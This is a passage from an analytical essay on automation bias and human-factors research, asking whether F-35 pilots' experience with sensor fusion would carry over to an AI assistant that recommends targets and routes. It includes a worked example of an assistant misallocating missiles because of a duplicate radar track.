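More automation therefore tended to improve performance when the system worked and worsen it when the system failed. The pattern was much stronger in six of the experiments, where the extra automation went beyond analysing information to choosing an action. In these, the correlation between the amount of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers reasoned that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation, so they are readier to take over when the machine stops.

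That −0.90 is the most important number for anyone planning an advising cockpit, but the evidence for it is weak. The study's list of results shows that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1.00. A correlation of −1 also doesn't measure the size of the loss, since people could do only slightly worse at every step and still produce it. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

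These experiments measured what happened when the automation stopped completely and people had to work by hand, but wrong advice is the more relevant danger. A pilot knows when an assistant has gone silent, but may simply follow a wrong recommendation. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, treats these as separate problems and compares missing advice with incorrect advice the first time a trusted aid fails. In a fighter, an enemy may well cause that first failure deliberately.

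*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* tested a division of labour closer to a fighter's, in which a computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots tracked more accurately in both automated conditions than in the manual one. They also responded faster to a monitoring task when they controlled weapon release than when the computer did everything. This supports leaving the shot to the pilot, as the F-35 does, but it doesn't show what happens if the computer recommends the shot and the pilot only has to agree.

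Christopher Wickens helped to write the four-stage model and much of the research that followed it, so criticism from other researchers is useful. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the automation researcher David Kaber, doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think simple and complex systems differ in kind, and they would rather derive principles from observing complex work. On that view, the F-35's record deserves more weight than 20 controlled approaches in a simulator, even though the record has no control group and censors have removed most of it.

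People can also make too little use of good advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged whether a signal was present, with help from an aid that gave its own verdict and an estimate of its certainty. The aid would have been about 93 percent accurate if it had missed signals and raised false alarms equally often. Participants still used it badly, and combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of human collaborators combined theirs. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, a study with 24 participants, suggests that advice about keeping aircraft apart can be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong.

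Newer research has focused on cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to pool this work because its findings were mixed. Some studies found that drivers' workload was about the same as in manual driving, and others found it unsuitable. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on. Like a pilot with a reliable assistant, a supervising driver has little to do until something goes wrong. The comparison is limited, though, because the driver can see the road and no one is jamming the car's sensors.

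### Would the F-35's lessons carry over?

Sceptics of machine advice can point out that its errors are harder to notice than errors in a fused picture. A pilot can usually spot a duplicate track. But if an assistant recommends attacking the northern pair of fighters when the eastern pair is more dangerous, the recommendation looks exactly as it would if it were right.

A wingman is also less help with this. He can check whether his own radar shows one aircraft or two, but he can only give an opinion on which pair to attack. If his assistant works from much the same tracks as the pilot's, that opinion may repeat the recommendation the pilot already has.

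Pilots would also learn less from debriefs. A debrief can expose a false track, but it can't show whether attacking the eastern pair would have gone better than attacking the northern pair, because nobody tried it. If the pilot followed the advice and survived, the advice will look good. Squadrons could replay the fight in a simulator with the other choice, but the result would depend on how well the simulator predicts the enemy's response.

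Another objection is that a pilot can't check advice by going back to a single sensor, as they can with a track they doubt. No sensor measures what a pilot should do, so a pilot who switches the assistant off has to work the problem out from the start, perhaps with 15 seconds left.

I would not put it quite so strongly, a defender of transfer might answer, because the tracks remain on the screen.

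The fused picture is the raw data against which the pilot can check the assistant's advice. If the assistant recommends attacking the northern pair, the pilot can look at that part of the picture and see whether the tracks are old, their ranges are uncertain or a friendly aircraft is in the way. In one respect this is easier than checking a track, because the pilot can see most of what the assistant used but never sees the signals behind a single sensor's track.

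Designers can make this check easier or harder. An earlier decision aid let users call up the raw data for any contact, because they had said they wanted it when deciding whether to engage. An assistant could likewise show the reasons for its recommendation, which would combine a command display with a status display.

Checking takes time, though, and the assistant is meant to save time. In the earlier example, the pilot with four uncrewed aircraft makes four decisions a minute, each taking ten seconds. If accepting a recommendation takes two seconds and checking it properly takes seven, the pilot saves 12 seconds a minute by checking every one and 32 by accepting every one. A busy pilot will be tempted to stop checking, especially after a long run of good advice.

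The other argument for transfer is that F-35 pilots noticed faults and found ways round them. The pilots at Hill, for example, knew when duplicates were likely to appear. Pilots would probably learn an assistant's tendencies in the same way, such as a bias towards the nearest target. This argument has merit, and the laboratory studies mostly don't test it, because participants rarely spend years with one aid.

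Almost all the faults that F-35 pilots are known to have caught were visible, such as duplicate tracks that show one aircraft as two. Bad advice is more like a merged track, which shows two aircraft as one and can look normal. The F-35 is therefore a fair guide to how pilots come to rely on software as it improves, but it offers little evidence of whether they would catch a plausible mistake.

An air force could test how pilots handle machine advice in the same kind of simulator trial that would test how they detect wrong tracks. One group would have only the fused picture, another would see several options with reasons, and a third would get a single recommendation. Instructors would include a few bad recommendations and record how many each advised group followed, how long pilots took to reject the rest, and how much good advice they rejected.

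### Advice built on a faulty track

An assistant that bases its advice on the fused picture inherits the picture's mistakes. Suppose an F-35 has two missiles left and its display shows three hostile symbols. Symbols 1 and 2 are close together and near the jet, and symbol 3 is farther away. But there are only two aircraft, because symbol 2 is a duplicate of symbol 1.

The assistant's task is to share out the missiles. Each has a 60 percent chance of destroying the aircraft it is fired at, independently of the other. The designers have told the assistant to count a near aircraft as worth 1 and the far one as worth 0.8, because the near ones are more urgent. The average value of each plan depends on what the symbols stand for:

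| Plan | If 1 and 2 are two aircraft | If 1 and 2 are one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| One missile each at 1 and 2 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| One missile each at 1 and 3 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

An assistant that treats the three symbols as three aircraft uses the left-hand column and recommends firing at 1 and 2. Both missiles go to one aircraft, and the other is free to attack. The assistant's reasoning is sound, and it would have passed a test on perfect tracks.

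The result changes if the fusion software also reports the probability, p, that 1 and 2 are the same aircraft. Firing at both is then worth 1.20 − 0.36p on average, which is less than 1.08 when p is more than a third, so even a moderate probability of a duplicate would lead the assistant to choose the better plan. Public descriptions of the F-35's software mention a covariance for each track and a confidence in its identity, but no figure for the chance that two symbols are one aircraft.

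Here too, an F-35 pilot's experience would help. Pilots have learned to suspect two symbols flying in step, so a pilot who looked at the map before agreeing might refuse. One who only heard "fire at 1 and 2" would miss that clue. If the software had instead merged two aircraft into one symbol, the assistant would advise firing a single missile at the pair, and nothing on the map would reveal the error.

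Misidentified threats cause a similar problem for routes. In 2022, F-35s could not identify an SA-20 that their pilots knew about from intelligence. Unless someone had entered the SA-20 by hand, route-planning software would have had no correct threat ring to avoid and might have drawn a path through the area.

Errors also add up, because advice usually depends on several tracks. If each track is right 95 percent of the time and a recommendation depends on six of them, all six are right only about 74 percent of the time, assuming independent errors. Wickens and Dixon found that diagnostic aids stop being useful at about that level of reliability. The comparison is rough, since many small errors would not change the recommendation, and their threshold came from a different kind of aid. But a picture that pilots regard as very good can still be an unreliable basis for advice.

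Some of those tracks may come from F-35s. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, describes a future system built around a crewed aircraft and networked with other forces, including the F-35. Engineers would therefore have to test an assistant on pictures with realistic duplicates, merged tracks and missing names. An assistant tested in the simulators at Hill in 2019, where fusion always worked, would have received a perfect score for the missile plan above.
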